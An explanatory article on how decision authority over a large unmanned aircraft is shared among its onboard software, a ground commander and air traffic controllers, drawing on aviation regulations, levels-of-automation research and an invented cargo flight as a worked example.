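# Sharing authority between an autonomous unmanned aircraft, its commander and air traffic controllers

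## The aircraft, the commander and the controller

An unmanned aircraft system (UAS) consists of an aircraft with no pilot on board, the ground station from which a person directs it, and the links between the two. Small ones photograph buildings and survey land. The largest have wingspans as long as an airliner's, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, expects future ones to carry cargo and passengers.

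Three parties make the decisions on a flight by one of these larger aircraft. Software on board can plan a route, avoid traffic and land. A commander on the ground is responsible for the flight. Air traffic controllers keep the aircraft apart from others and tell the commander where it may go. In an airliner, the commander shares a cockpit with the software and can look out of the window, feel a vibration and take hold of the controls. In a UAS, the commander reaches the software only through a radio or satellite link. A UAS therefore needs explicit rules for matters that a cockpit crew settles at a glance, including who decides what and whose decision stands when two of the three parties disagree.

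In *Section 3. Large UAS (MGOW 55 Pounds or More)*, the FAA applies its certification and operating rules to these parts as one system: the aircraft, the crew and their qualifications, the control station and the command links. A fault in a ground computer is therefore a fault in the aircraft system, much as an engine fault would be.

The commander goes by several names. US rules use "pilot in command", some companies use "multi-vehicle supervisor", and British rules use "remote pilot". The UK Civil Aviation Authority's glossary, *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2020), has a definition of "remote pilot" that suits modern aircraft well, because it includes people who never touch the controls. Under this definition, a remote pilot is a human being responsible for conducting the flight safely, either by working the flight controls or, when the aircraft flies automatically,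 by monitoring its course and remaining able to change it at any time.

### What the software does that an autopilot does not

Autopilots have flown aircraft for more than a century. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), a study of the barriers to more autonomous flight, traces them back to the Sperry autopilot of 1912, which kept an aeroplane straight and level without a pilot touching the controls. Its makers demonstrated it in Paris in 1914 while both pilots stood on the wings. In 1947 an autopilot flew a C-53 transport across the Atlantic, including take-off and landing.

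All of these machines held a course that a person had chosen, whereas an onboard decision system chooses among courses itself. The National Research Council explains the difference with a model from air combat, the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Suppose a line of thunderstorms lies across the route. An autopilot set to a heading and a height will hold both and fly straight into the storm. An onboard decision system observes the storm on its weather radar. It orients by working out that the storm and the aircraft will meet in, say, twelve minutes. It decides whether to detour north, detour south or wait by comparing the options on fuel and terrain. It acts by passing a new course to the autopilot, and then it observes again.

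The boundary between automation and autonomy is less clear than the example suggests. A digital flight control system also runs through a decision cycle, perhaps thirty times a second, though it decides only how far to move a control surface. The National Research Council found no single feature that separates the two, so it tabulated how each tends to behave. Both usually react to their surroundings and stand in for human actions. Advanced automation rarely handles situations beyond the routine, while advanced autonomy usually does. Autonomous systems also tend to respond differently to identical inputs, and to make weighted judgements, which automated ones never do. The difference that matters most for dividing authority is that an autonomous system can potentially make mistakes of perception and judgement. An autopilot can break, but it cannot misjudge a storm because it does not assess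 weather. Once software can make the kinds of mistakes a pilot makes, somebody must be able to notice them and somebody must be responsible for the result.

### The links

The command link carries the commander's orders up to the aircraft and reports of its position and condition down. Even when the link works, it introduces a delay. The Civil Aviation Authority measures this latency as the time for the whole round trip from ground station to aircraft and back, including the time the aircraft takes to process the request. The National Research Council recounts that in the 1990s satellite links let military crews sit very far from their aircraft, but the delay ruled out flying by hand. Designers therefore automated take-off and landing, where a late correction is most dangerous. The first ground station for the Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft, appeared in 1998 and had no stick or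 rudder pedals. Its crew sent instructions and the aircraft flew itself. The software has some of its authority because distance delays the commander's control, so designers could not return that authority to the commander even if they wanted to.

When the command link fails completely, a condition called lost link, the commander can no longer manage the flight and the aircraft continues on whatever plan it already has.

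The second link, between the commander and the controller, is mostly speech. According to the FAA, commanders of large unmanned aircraft in controlled airspace generally talk to controllers over the ordinary radio frequencies or a ground line, and they use the same standard phrases as any other pilot. If the commander speaks through a radio on the aircraft, losing the link to the aircraft may also cut the commander off from the controller. This helps to explain why the *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019) proposes putting the ground station's telephone number in the flight plan. The report came from the UAS in Controlled Airspace Aviation Rulemaking Committee, a panel that advised the FAA.

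The aircraft and the controller exchange very little information directly. Many large unmanned aircraft carry a transponder, a device that replies to radar signals with the aircraft's identity and height, so the controller can see where the aircraft is. Only the commander can tell the controller what the software is about to do, and the commander must first receive that information over the command link.

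### Clearances, and reading them back

Large unmanned aircraft usually fly under instrument flight rules. The commander files a flight plan, the aircraft navigates by its instruments, and controllers separate it from other flights under the same rules. Under the alternative, visual flight rules, pilots look out for other aircraft and steer around them. The 2019 committee wanted unmanned aircraft to "file and fly" under instrument flight rules routinely, without a special waiver for each operation.

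Controllers direct such a flight by issuing clearances. The FAA's *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* (2015) defines a clearance as an authorisation to proceed under specified conditions in controlled airspace, given to prevent collisions between known aircraft. A clearance normally contains a limit (often the destination airport), a departure procedure, a route, a height and, if the controller expects a delay, holding instructions. It does not permit a pilot to break a rule or fly unsafely. During the flight the controller can amend the clearance or issue an instruction such as a turn, which the FAA expects the pilot to begin promptly.

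The pilot then repeats the important numbers (heights, headings and runways), as in one of the FAA's examples, "Climbing to Flight Level three three zero, United Twelve." The controller must check this readback and correct it if it is wrong or incomplete, according to a passage of the FAA's manual reprinted in Angle of Attack's *AIM DECODED*. The FAA deliberately makes the responsibilities of pilot and controller overlap in many areas, so that when one fails the other has a chance to make up for it.

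A correct readback shows that the commander heard the right number, but not that the aircraft received it. A pilot in a cockpit can also read back one height and set another, but the commander of a UAS has to send the number over a link that may be slow, to software that may be following a different plan. The controller watches the radar to find out whether the aircraft follows the instruction.

Clearances provide standard separation only between flights under instrument rules, and visual flights may be in the same airspace without the controller's knowledge. In clear weather the pilot has to see and avoid them. A UAS has no pilot on board to do this, so the FAA requires some other means of staying well clear of other traffic. The sensors, alerts and guidance used for this are called detect and avoid. For the same reason, the FAA's *Section 5. 14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations* bars controllers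 from telling an unmanned aircraft to follow another aircraft by sight, a common way of lining up arrivals at a busy airport.

### Authority, responsibility and the law

Authority is the right to make a decision and have it carried out, and responsibility is being answerable for the outcome. Aviation law has traditionally given both to one person, the pilot in command. The legal definition, quoted in the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Who's the boss*, gives this person "final authority and responsibility" for the operation and safety of the flight.

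An onboard decision system separates authority from responsibility. A manufacturer can give software the authority to turn an aircraft away from a collision without anyone's approval, but nobody can discipline the software or take away its licence if the turn was a mistake. Responsibility stays with people, so the commander may have to answer for a decision that he or she did not make, did not know about, or had no time to stop. This separation causes most of the difficulty in dividing authority over a flight.

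United States law starts from two rules that appear at first to contradict each other. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot in command directly responsible for, and the final authority over, the operation of the aircraft. *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* (1989) forbids the same pilot to deviate from a clearance without an amended one, except in an emergency or in response to a resolution advisory, which is a collision-avoidance system's order to climb or descend at once. It also forbids anyone to fly contrary to a controller's instruction in controlled airspace, except in an emergency.

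The two rules are compatible because the controller, who knows the traffic, decides how to arrange it, while the pilot, who knows the aircraft, decides whether it can safely comply. A pilot who thinks a clearance would endanger the aircraft has a duty to ask for another, and the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) advises controllers to honour the request as far as safety and practicality allow. If an emergency leaves no time to ask, the pilot may break the flight rules, but only to the extent that the emergency requires. The pilot must then tell the controller as soon as possible and, according to the FAA's *Chapter 6. Emergency Procedures* (2015), obtain an amended clearance. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards. "Final authority" is therefore much narrower than the phrase suggests, since in normal operations the commander follows the controller's instructions. The FAA requires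 the same of the commander of a large UAS.

Under the exception for resolution advisories, the law already lets a machine's order override a human controller's clearance, at least where a pilot carries the order out. However, neither rule covers software that acts by itself. The emergency power belongs to the pilot in command, a person, and the text does not make clear whether an aircraft that has lost its link can use that power on the commander's behalf.

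### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers often sort these arrangements by the person's place in the decision loop. With a person in the loop, the software may propose an action, but nothing happens until the person approves it. With a person on the loop, the software acts while the person watches and can step in. With the person out of the loop, the software acts and the person cannot intervene. The Civil Aviation Authority has rough equivalents under other names. Systems it calls "highly automated" wait for human input, such as confirmation of a proposed action. Those it calls "high authority" evaluate, select and act without human input. In an "autonomous operation", the remote pilot cannot intervene.

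The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation standards, uses a similar test and defines an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow a pilot to intervene. The National Research Council called this definition unfortunate, since hardly anyone would design an aircraft to shut its operators out. It preferred "does not require" to "does not allow". The objection seems right. If designers always leave room for intervention, a failed link or a shortage of time is usually what puts a commander out of the loop. A commander may be on the loop for hours of cruising flight, in the loop for a change of route, and out of it the moment the link drops. If the link takes two seconds and an avoidance manoeuvre has to begin within one, the commander is nominally on the loop but in practice out of it.

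Military unmanned aircraft have long flown with a person on or out of the loop, largely in airspace set aside for them. The same arrangement is now reaching shared civil airspace. Joby Aviation announced in *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) that a converted Cessna Caravan had crossed the country in stages in September 2026, flying 3,199 miles without a control input from the safety pilot on board. According to the company's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026), a pilot in command on the ground supervises the system, updates the flight plan and talks to controllers over the aircraft's radios.

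### An invented cargo flight

The following invented flight illustrates the problems that the three parties face. An unmanned turboprop carries freight from a busy airport to a small one without a control tower. It flies on an instrument flight plan at 190 knots, or about half a nautical mile every ten seconds. One commander supervises it from a ground station out of sight of both airports. Controllers direct it most of the way. Near the destination, local pilots announce their positions to one another by radio and agree on a landing order among themselves.

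Five moments on this flight call for a decision.

1. A storm on the route. The aircraft's radar shows thunderstorms 40 nautical miles ahead, nearly thirteen minutes away. The onboard decision system has found a way round. The clearance does not cover the detour, and the commander has not yet looked at it.

2. An intruding aircraft. A light aircraft under visual rules, out of contact with the controller, is converging from the left. A question to the commander would use up some of the seconds that remain.

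3. A controller's turn instruction. The controller wants an immediate right turn to make room for an airliner. The new heading points back towards the storm.

4. A lost link. The command link fails during the descent. The controller can see the aircraft on radar but has nobody to talk to on the frequency, and the pilots around the small airport hear no announcement from it.

5. A commander's override. The link returns with the aircraft on its final approach. The sensors on board show a clear runway, and the software is continuing to land. The commander suspects that there is a vehicle on the runway and orders the aircraft to climb away.

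## Dividing the work between person and machine

Each of the five moments on the cargo flight involves several smaller tasks, and somebody has to decide in advance whether a person, a machine or both will do each one. Engineers call this function allocation. Designers traditionally gave a task wholly to a person or wholly to a machine, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study of people and computers sharing a control task. This all-or-nothing choice does not suit a task such as a detour round a storm, where the software can find the route and the commander can still decide whether to fly it.

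### Ten levels of automation

The best-known finer scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles remotely. It ranks, from 1 to 10, the ways a person and a computer can share a decision. The table below paraphrases the condensed version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) and applies it to the storm.

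| Level | What the computer does | With a storm ahead of the cargo aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The commander studies the weather and draws a detour alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists every flyable route |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows one route north and one south |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The software recommends north, and the commander enters the route |
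| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The commander presses "approve" and the aircraft turns |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto | The aircraft turns in 30 seconds unless the commander objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The aircraft turns and reports the turn |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The commander has to query the new heading |
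| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it chooses to | The commander may never hear of the turn |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The commander has no part in the turn |

At level 5, management by consent, the aircraft makes a turn only if its commander approves, while at level 6, management by exception, it turns unless the commander objects. This difference matters more on an unmanned aircraft than in a cockpit, because the commander's silence may only mean that a message never crossed the command link.

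The scale also mixes who chooses, which distinguishes levels 1 to 6, with what the person is told afterwards, which is the only difference among levels 7 to 9. It leaves out the air traffic controller, even though at all ten levels the detour normally needs an amended clearance from the controller.

### Four stages of a task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided each task into four stages and allowed a different level of automation in each. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They correspond closely to the observe-orient-decide-act loop.

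Dividing the work into four stages distinguishes machines that a single number might put together in the middle of the scale. An early autopilot did only the acting and left the other three stages to the pilot. An airliner's collision-avoidance system usually does the opposite. It tracks the other aircraft, calculates the danger and selects a climb or descent, and the pilot then flies the manoeuvre.

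The cargo aircraft likewise has no single level, because a level describes one stage of one task at one moment. When the aircraft meets the storm, its radar and software gather and analyse weather data without being asked. The software then decides at level 5, which requires approval, and the autopilot flies the approved route. When the light aircraft closes from the left, the same software may decide at level 7.

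To choose a level of automation for each stage, a designer using the model first considers the likely effects on people: mental workload, situation awareness, loss of skill and complacency (the habit of trusting a machine without checking it). The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action could do. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination. With the storm software, the commander no longer has to draw a route, but does have to check the software's route and explain it to a controller.

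### The European agency's AI levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used the four stages as the starting point for a scheme of levels in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the technique of deriving software's behaviour from data. The levels reflect how much authority the human user keeps, where authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

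| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | A display that predicts where traffic will go |
| 1B | Helps the user to choose | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction; the user can check every decision | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
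| 2B | Makes some decisions itself; the user can intervene in every action | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a single pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override it where safety requires, after an alert | Limited | A supervisor of many unmanned aircraft ends one flight after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | An aircraft that nobody oversees |

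EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0 in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. This level covers AI that processes information with no direct user and no link to a decision. The 2024 guidance covered only Levels 1 and 2, and in June EASA (2026) published a draft that extends it to Level 3.

Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's levels, these do not change during a flight. A system takes the highest level that any of its capabilities reaches, and an applicant in doubt must assume the higher one. Level 3 appears to be the right class for the whole cargo aircraft system if machine learning helps the aircraft fly on alone without a command link. Level 2 requires that the user be able to intervene in every decision or action, which the commander cannot do without that link. The Level 3 class would also apply in cruise, when the aircraft requests permission for nearly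 every change and so looks like Level 2A.

That makes sense for a regulator deciding how much proof to demand, since the hardest case should set the standard, but it is much less useful to a commander who wants to know what the aircraft will do in the next minute. The 2024 scheme also classifies only systems that contain machine learning, so a conventionally programmed system with the same power over the aircraft has no level. EASA expects Levels 1 and 2 to leave today's accountability arrangements unchanged, but accepts that giving full authority to a Level 3 system will require rethinking who is accountable for it.

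### Separation from other traffic, task by task

Both scales describe one person and one machine. *A Framework for Assessment of Autonomy Challenges in Air Traffic Management*, by Idris, Dao and colleagues at NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, adds the controller by placing each air traffic function on two axes. One axis runs from human to machine, and the other from central control by the ground service to control by the aircraft and their operators. Each axis has four steps, so there are 16 possible positions for a function.

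The two axes separate two meanings of "autonomous" that people easily confuse. A pilot who keeps clear of other aircraft by eye, with no controller and no software, is independent of the ground but uses no automation. If a computer in a control centre steered every aircraft, control would be highly automated but the aircraft would have no independence. Idris and colleagues sorted the functions into groups such as navigation, safety, orderly flow, security and fleet planning. The safety group includes keeping aircraft apart, which they call separation assurance.

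Chatterji, Bulusu and colleagues, in *Functional Allocation Approach for Separation Assurance for Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, divided separation into small actions and named who performs each. A dispatcher, the airline employee who plans flights, prepares the flight plan and obtains the weather. The controller supplies radar tracks, and the aircraft's main computer supplies data from its own sensors. The controller, the commander and the onboard computer then work in parallel. Each checks present distances, predicts the paths of nearby aircraft, and works out where and when two of them will be closest. If the gap looks too small, each tries out changes of speed, heading or height until one removes the conflict.

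The controller works from ground surveillance, the commander from a traffic display in the ground station, and the onboard computer from sensors on the aircraft. Chatterji and colleagues suggest comparing their three solutions as a check. A comparison can reveal that the controller's solution is a left turn and the computer's is a right turn, but somebody still has to choose between them. The aircraft manoeuvres only if the commander sends a solution over the command link or the onboard computer flies its own.

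Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, in *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, used the time remaining to settle who should lead. They listed five agents (the controller, the controller's software, the commander, the ground station's software and the aircraft) and gave each a primary role, an assisting role or no role in every stage. With one commander per aircraft and a working link, the allocation changes as two aircraft converge:

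- While the conflict is still far off, the controller leads in assessing it and planning a solution. The commander can help by reporting what the aircraft is able to do.
- When too little time remains for the controller to work out a solution and pass it on, the commander leads with the help of detect-and-avoid equipment. The controller supplies information about other traffic.
- When the commander no longer has time to react, the aircraft leads. Ground software may still assist.

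At every distance the aircraft has the primary role in carrying out the solution, because nothing improves until it manoeuvres.

Sakakeeny and colleagues give no times in seconds for these handovers, so the figures here are invented to illustrate the reasoning behind them. A party can lead only while the time left exceeds the time needed to notice the conflict, choose a manoeuvre, pass it on and let the aircraft move clear. If the controller takes 15 seconds to notice and plan, 10 to give the instruction and hear the readback, and the commander takes 8 to enter it, the link adds 2 and the aircraft needs 25 to reach a safe distance, the controller must start at least 60 seconds ahead. A commander who takes 10 seconds to notice and plan, and skips the radio exchange, needs 45. Software that reacts in one second needs 26. Real figures vary with the link, the traffic and the people. With a slower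 link, the commander would have to start earlier, but the software would not.

The whole sequence shifts towards the machine if the commander has several aircraft to watch, and after a lost link the aircraft leads at every distance. The scheme is a reasoned proposal that Sakakeeny and colleagues did not test on pilots or controllers. They noted that a primary role means authority and "not always responsibility", but left open the hardest problem, which is whether the commander should still answer for an aircraft that has taken the lead.

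### Who may change the allocation

If the right division of work changes during a flight, someone has to be able to change who does what. *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) treats the power to make that change as a second layer of authority. It describes an unmanned aircraft with three landing modes: the operator flies it by hand, the aircraft lands itself with no possibility of intervention, or the aircraft lands itself but the operator can disconnect the autopilot and take over. The mode determines who controls the landing, but the mode itself has to be chosen, and the operator's choice may differ from the machine's.

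In adaptable automation the person chooses the level of automation, while in adaptive automation the machine chooses it, usually based on signs that the person is overloaded or the situation has changed. The two can also be combined, as when the machine proposes a new level and waits for approval. The ten levels therefore also apply to the decision about which level to use.

An adaptive system needs some estimate of how busy the person is. Saget and colleagues designed an adaptive interface for a single operator supervising a dozen small rotorcraft on patrol over a simulated airbase. Their software would distinguish four states: no recent commands from the operator, at least one command in the last few minutes, one recent alarm, and several recent alarms. Another version would keep a running score, adding a fixed amount for each alarm or command and gradually discounting old ones. In quiet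 periods, the interface would leave more of the communication work to the operator to prevent boredom. During an intrusion, it would take over more of that work. The design is cautious because it adapts the communication between operator and machine, not control of the aircraft. Saget and colleagues report no trial of it.

Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (2012). Participants analysed images while supervising simulated unmanned vehicles. In one condition they set the level of automation themselves, and in the other the computer set it according to their performance on four types of task. When participants set the level, they detected changes better and were more confident in their decisions, but their workload was higher. The finding favours leaving the choice with the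 commander when there is time to make it. It gives less support for doing so in an emergency, when choosing a mode would add to an already excessive workload. The image analysis also did not require participants to follow a controller's instructions.

Adaptable automation also has a physical limit on an unmanned aircraft. The commander selects the mode over the same link that carries every other command, so if the link fails, the division of work stays at its last setting unless the aircraft can change it on its own. The response to a lost link, at least, therefore has to be adaptive.

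Handing control back from the machine to a person is also risky. Idris and colleagues point out that people who have been overseeing a reliable machine may have become complacent, lost track of the situation or lost the skill they now need. If the cargo aircraft returned control to its commander in the middle of an avoidance turn, the commander would have legal authority but might not be ready to use it. It would be better for the machine to finish the turn, steady the aircraft and then offer control.

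### Matching authority, ability and responsibility

Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues proposed a test for such arrangements in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (2012), which draws on work with aircraft and cars. They argue that authority, ability and responsibility should be consistent. Nobody should have authority over a task without the ability to perform it, or responsibility for a task without enough authority over it. Ability includes having the information, time and skill.

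In one possible allocation for the intruding light aircraft, the software turns the cargo aircraft away by itself, the ground station shows a "cancel" button, and the operator's manual makes the commander responsible for every manoeuvre. The turn has to begin within three seconds of the alert, and the alert takes one second to arrive, but a commander needs perhaps ten seconds to understand the traffic. This allocation fails because the commander has the authority to cancel the turn and full responsibility for it, but no ability to use the button sensibly. A larger button or a louder alarm would not fix this. An alert two minutes earlier might, because it would give the commander time to understand the traffic. Otherwise, responsibility for that turn has to move, for example to the company that designed the software or the operator that chose to use it.

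Giving the software too little authority can also fail the test. Suppose the designers allowed only the commander to abandon a landing, and the aircraft's cameras show a truck on the runway just after the link has dropped. The software could avoid the truck but is not authorized to, and the commander cannot order it to without the link.

The test does not produce a number, and people can disagree about how much ability is enough. It is useful because a designer has to check the three things separately. On the ten-level scale, the avoidance turn would be a 7 no matter who was accountable for it afterwards.

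### The case against levels

Some critics want to abandon levels of autonomy. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended this for military systems in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It objected that levels draw attention to the computer, when success depends on how the computer and its operators work together. A single level also poorly describes a mission in which the division of work changes from phase to phase. The board wanted designers to state which cognitive functions the person and the computer would each perform in each phase, and to consider everyone involved, from the operator to the mission commander.

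Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues took this further in *Coactive Design* (2014), arguing that the important property of joint work is interdependence, meaning how each party relies on the other, even in a task that one of them could do alone. The software on the cargo aircraft might choose the detour without help, but it still relies on the commander for the information that the controller is about to close the airspace to the north, and the commander relies on the software for information about how fast the storm is growing. They would therefore have the designer ask whether each party can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it when necessary. An aircraft at level 5 might meet all three conditions or none of them.

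Another objection to a single scale is that it treats control as a fixed quantity, when the machine can often gain control without the person losing any. A planner that draws five safe routes and lets the commander drag any of them to a new position adds automation and also gives the commander more control. Sheridan himself expressed surprise in 2000 at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

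Defenders reply that levels have measurable effects on people. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* explains that research on intermediate levels began partly as an attempt to keep operators involved, and so preserve their situation awareness and ability to step in. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also tended to weaken situation awareness and leave people worse at coping when the automation failed. These harms became most likely once automation moved beyond analysing information to selecting actions, two functions that the four stages distinguish.

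That result is good evidence for keeping levels and stages in research, and regulators will probably still need a few broad classes. But the critics are right that levels leave out most of what matters for building an aircraft. A designer who knows that the storm decision is at level 5 still does not know what to show the commander, what to tell the controller or what should happen if nobody answers. NASA's task-by-task method comes closer to what the Defense Science Board asked for, and a designer using it can still give each task a level as well as a description.

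### The cargo flight, phase by phase

In the National Academies' workshop record *Near-Term Human-Systems Integration Challenges with UAS Automation* (2018), the researcher Ellen Bass described a five-step method for deciding how much automation each task needs. She and a colleague had submitted it to the FAA. The designer defines the possible kinds of allocation between person and machine, analyses the tasks, sorts them into types, writes rules for allocating each type, and then assigns each task a recommended minimum level of automation. Bass left evaluating the method to future work.

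Automatic landing caused one of the fiercest arguments while Bass and colleagues were preparing their recommendations. Some pilots saw no need for it because they could land an unmanned aircraft themselves. Bass asked what would happen if a gust struck and the link failed in the last 50 feet. The pilots were assuming good conditions, but a minimum requirement has to cover emergencies like this. The aircraft needs some authority during take-off for the same reason. Chatterji and colleagues describe software that can abandon a take-off if an engine or the link fails or the aircraft strays from the centreline. The commander can also order this from the ground. They would let the commander override the onboard computer except in time-critical actions.

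The table shows one possible allocation for the cargo flight. The last column gives the machine's share of each decision on the ten-level scale. Under US rules the commander is responsible even for decisions the aircraft makes alone, and those decisions are the most likely to fail the test of matching authority, ability and responsibility.

| Phase | Task | Who gathers and analyses | Who decides | Who acts | Level |
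|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before departure | Choose route and fuel | Dispatcher and planning software | Commander, with a clearance from the controller | Commander loads the plan | 4 |
| Taxi | Follow the taxi route | Aircraft's cameras and airport map | Controller gives the route; commander accepts it | Aircraft steers and stops short of runways | 5 |
| Take-off | Continue or abandon | Aircraft; commander watches | Aircraft or commander can abandon | Aircraft | 7 |
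| Cruise | Go round the storm | Aircraft | Aircraft proposes, commander approves, controller clears | Aircraft | 5 |
| Cruise | Keep apart from traffic minutes away | Controller, with ground software | Controller; commander can refuse an unsafe instruction | Commander sends the command; aircraft flies it | 4 |
| Any airborne phase | Avoid traffic seconds away | Aircraft | Aircraft | Aircraft turns or changes height, then reports | 7 |
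| Descent | Continue after the link fails | Aircraft | Aircraft, within a plan the commander loaded earlier | Aircraft; commander telephones the controller | 10 in effect, until the link returns |
| Approach to the small airport | Join the landing order | Commander listens to local pilots; aircraft tracks them | Commander, using a suggested position | Aircraft | 5 |
| Landing | Land or climb away | Aircraft's sensors; commander watches | Aircraft or commander can break off the landing | Aircraft | 7 |

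## What the commander and the aircraft tell each other

In the allocation above, the commander approves the detour round the storm and the aircraft flies it. The commander therefore needs to know what the software proposes and why, and the software needs the commander's goals and the limits on what it may do without approval. All of this information has to cross the command link, so the commander sees only what the designers chose to transmit and display.

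### Four ways to give an order

The commander could steer the aircraft around the storm with four kinds of order. Each kind in the table leaves more to the software than the one above it.

| Kind of order | What the commander sends | What the aircraft works out |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Continuous movements of a stick and throttle | Almost nothing |
| Waypoints | A list of positions and heights | How to steer from each position to the next |
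| Task | "Go round the storm to the north and rejoin the route" | The waypoints |
| Goal with constraints | "Land by 15:00 with 45 minutes of fuel left, and stay 20 nautical miles from thunderstorms" | Whether to detour at all, on which side and at what speed |

Delay on the link affects manual control most, since the cargo aircraft travels about 640 feet in two seconds. It matters less with waypoints because the aircraft steers between them by itself. But a list of waypoints does not include the reason for the detour. If the storm drifts onto the new route, software that has only the list cannot determine whether moving a waypoint would help the commander or defeat the purpose of the detour.

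Tasks and goals include the purpose of the flight, but they also let the aircraft surprise its commander more often. Given only an arrival time, a fuel reserve and a distance to keep from storms, the software might turn south when the commander expected it to turn north, or fly low over a town to avoid a headwind. The commander has to think of every constraint that matters and state it before the aircraft violates it.

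Goals also fit badly with air traffic control, because the software has to turn its plan into a specific route before the commander can ask for a clearance. When the controller orders an immediate right turn, the commander should be able to pass that order to the aircraft unchanged, so an aircraft that accepts goals also needs to accept simpler orders.

A commander can usefully send an aircraft much besides orders. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, worked with emergency crews on a system of small drones that search a river for a drowning person. Besides giving orders, people in this system supply facts, answer the drones' questions and change their permissions. In one scenario, a drone has found the victim, and its software must decide whether to send for a flotation device by comparing the delivery time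 with the rescue boat's expected arrival. The boat's crew can correct that estimate. In another, a drone with a low battery would normally fly home, but a person can forbid this while the drone is doing something critical.

On the cargo flight, suppose the controller tells the commander that the airspace to the north will close in ten minutes. The commander could order the aircraft to go south. Telling the aircraft about the closure would be better, because its software could then rule out the north, and still rule it out when the storm moves and the aircraft has to plan again.

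### Calling a play

Writing out a goal, its constraints and a set of permissions for every storm would take too long. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman's Playbook, a design for delegating work to automation, is modelled on team sports, where a coach calls a play by name and players who have practised it work out the details on the field. With an interface like this, the commander picks a named play and specifies as much of it as time allows. The software fills in the rest within limits that people agreed on beforehand.

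The US Air Force's IMPACT system uses plays to let one person manage a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes these plays as templates, such as reconnaissance of a route with a chosen number of aircraft and ground vehicles. The project aimed in part to develop software that could recommend a play. The operator can revise the constraints behind a plan and ask for further reasons for it.

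For the cargo flight, a play called "go round weather" might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Part of the play | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Pass the storm and rejoin the cleared route beyond it |
| Limits | Stay 20 nautical miles from any thunderstorm; keep the present height; add no more than 10 minutes; land with at least 45 minutes of fuel |
| Permissions | May plan and replan the detour without asking; may change speed by up to 15 knots; may not leave the cleared route until the commander confirms a new clearance |
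| Report back when | A route is ready; no route meets the limits; the storm's movement would make the detour break a limit; the aircraft has rejoined its route |

A commander in a hurry can send "go round weather, north" and accept the standard values for everything else. A commander with more time can raise the distance to 30 miles or place a waypoint by hand. The aircraft should reply with its planned route drawn on the map, so the commander can check whether the software interpreted "north" as intended. Repeating the order back, as pilots do with a clearance, would prove only that the message arrived.

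Writing the play down also exposes a gap in it. The software can replan in seconds, but the clearance covers only one route. If the storm moves towards that route and the controller is too busy to amend the clearance, the aircraft must either fly within 20 miles of the storm or leave the cleared route without permission. The play must specify in advance which rule takes priority. For example, it might reduce the minimum distance to 15 miles and have the aircraft slow down while the commander asks for an amended clearance.

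Plays work for situations that somebody foresaw. This play doesn't cover the controller's sudden instruction to turn right, so the commander needs a plain heading command that suspends it. The aircraft should then report the suspension and wait, because if it resumed the play by itself, it would turn back across the airliner's path.

### Directing a wingman from a cockpit

Military pilots need this kind of delegation even more than civil commanders do. Several air forces are developing unmanned wingmen, which fly alongside a fighter under its pilot's direction. A pilot already flying one aircraft cannot steer a second by hand and has little time to place waypoints for it. The pilot can, however, give it a task, such as patrolling an area, and return attention to it when it reports.

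In October 2025 an F-22 fighter pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an unmanned jet made by General Atomics, in a flight over Nevada. In February 2026 a person at a ground console sent commands to mission software on board the YFQ-42A, a prototype wingman built by the same company for the US Air Force. Both flights demonstrated that an aircraft can carry out such orders. Only the F-22 flight had a pilot giving orders from another aircraft, and one successful flight does not establish how many mistakes a pilot would make when directing several wingmen against an opponent.

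### What the aircraft should report

In the other direction, the commander needs six kinds of information from the aircraft:

- its status, including position, fuel, faults and which tasks the software is handling;
- its current intention, meaning what it will do next if nobody intervenes;
- the reasons for that intention;
- the predicted result;
- the uncertainty in the prediction;
- the limits of its ability, including facts that the software has no way of knowing.

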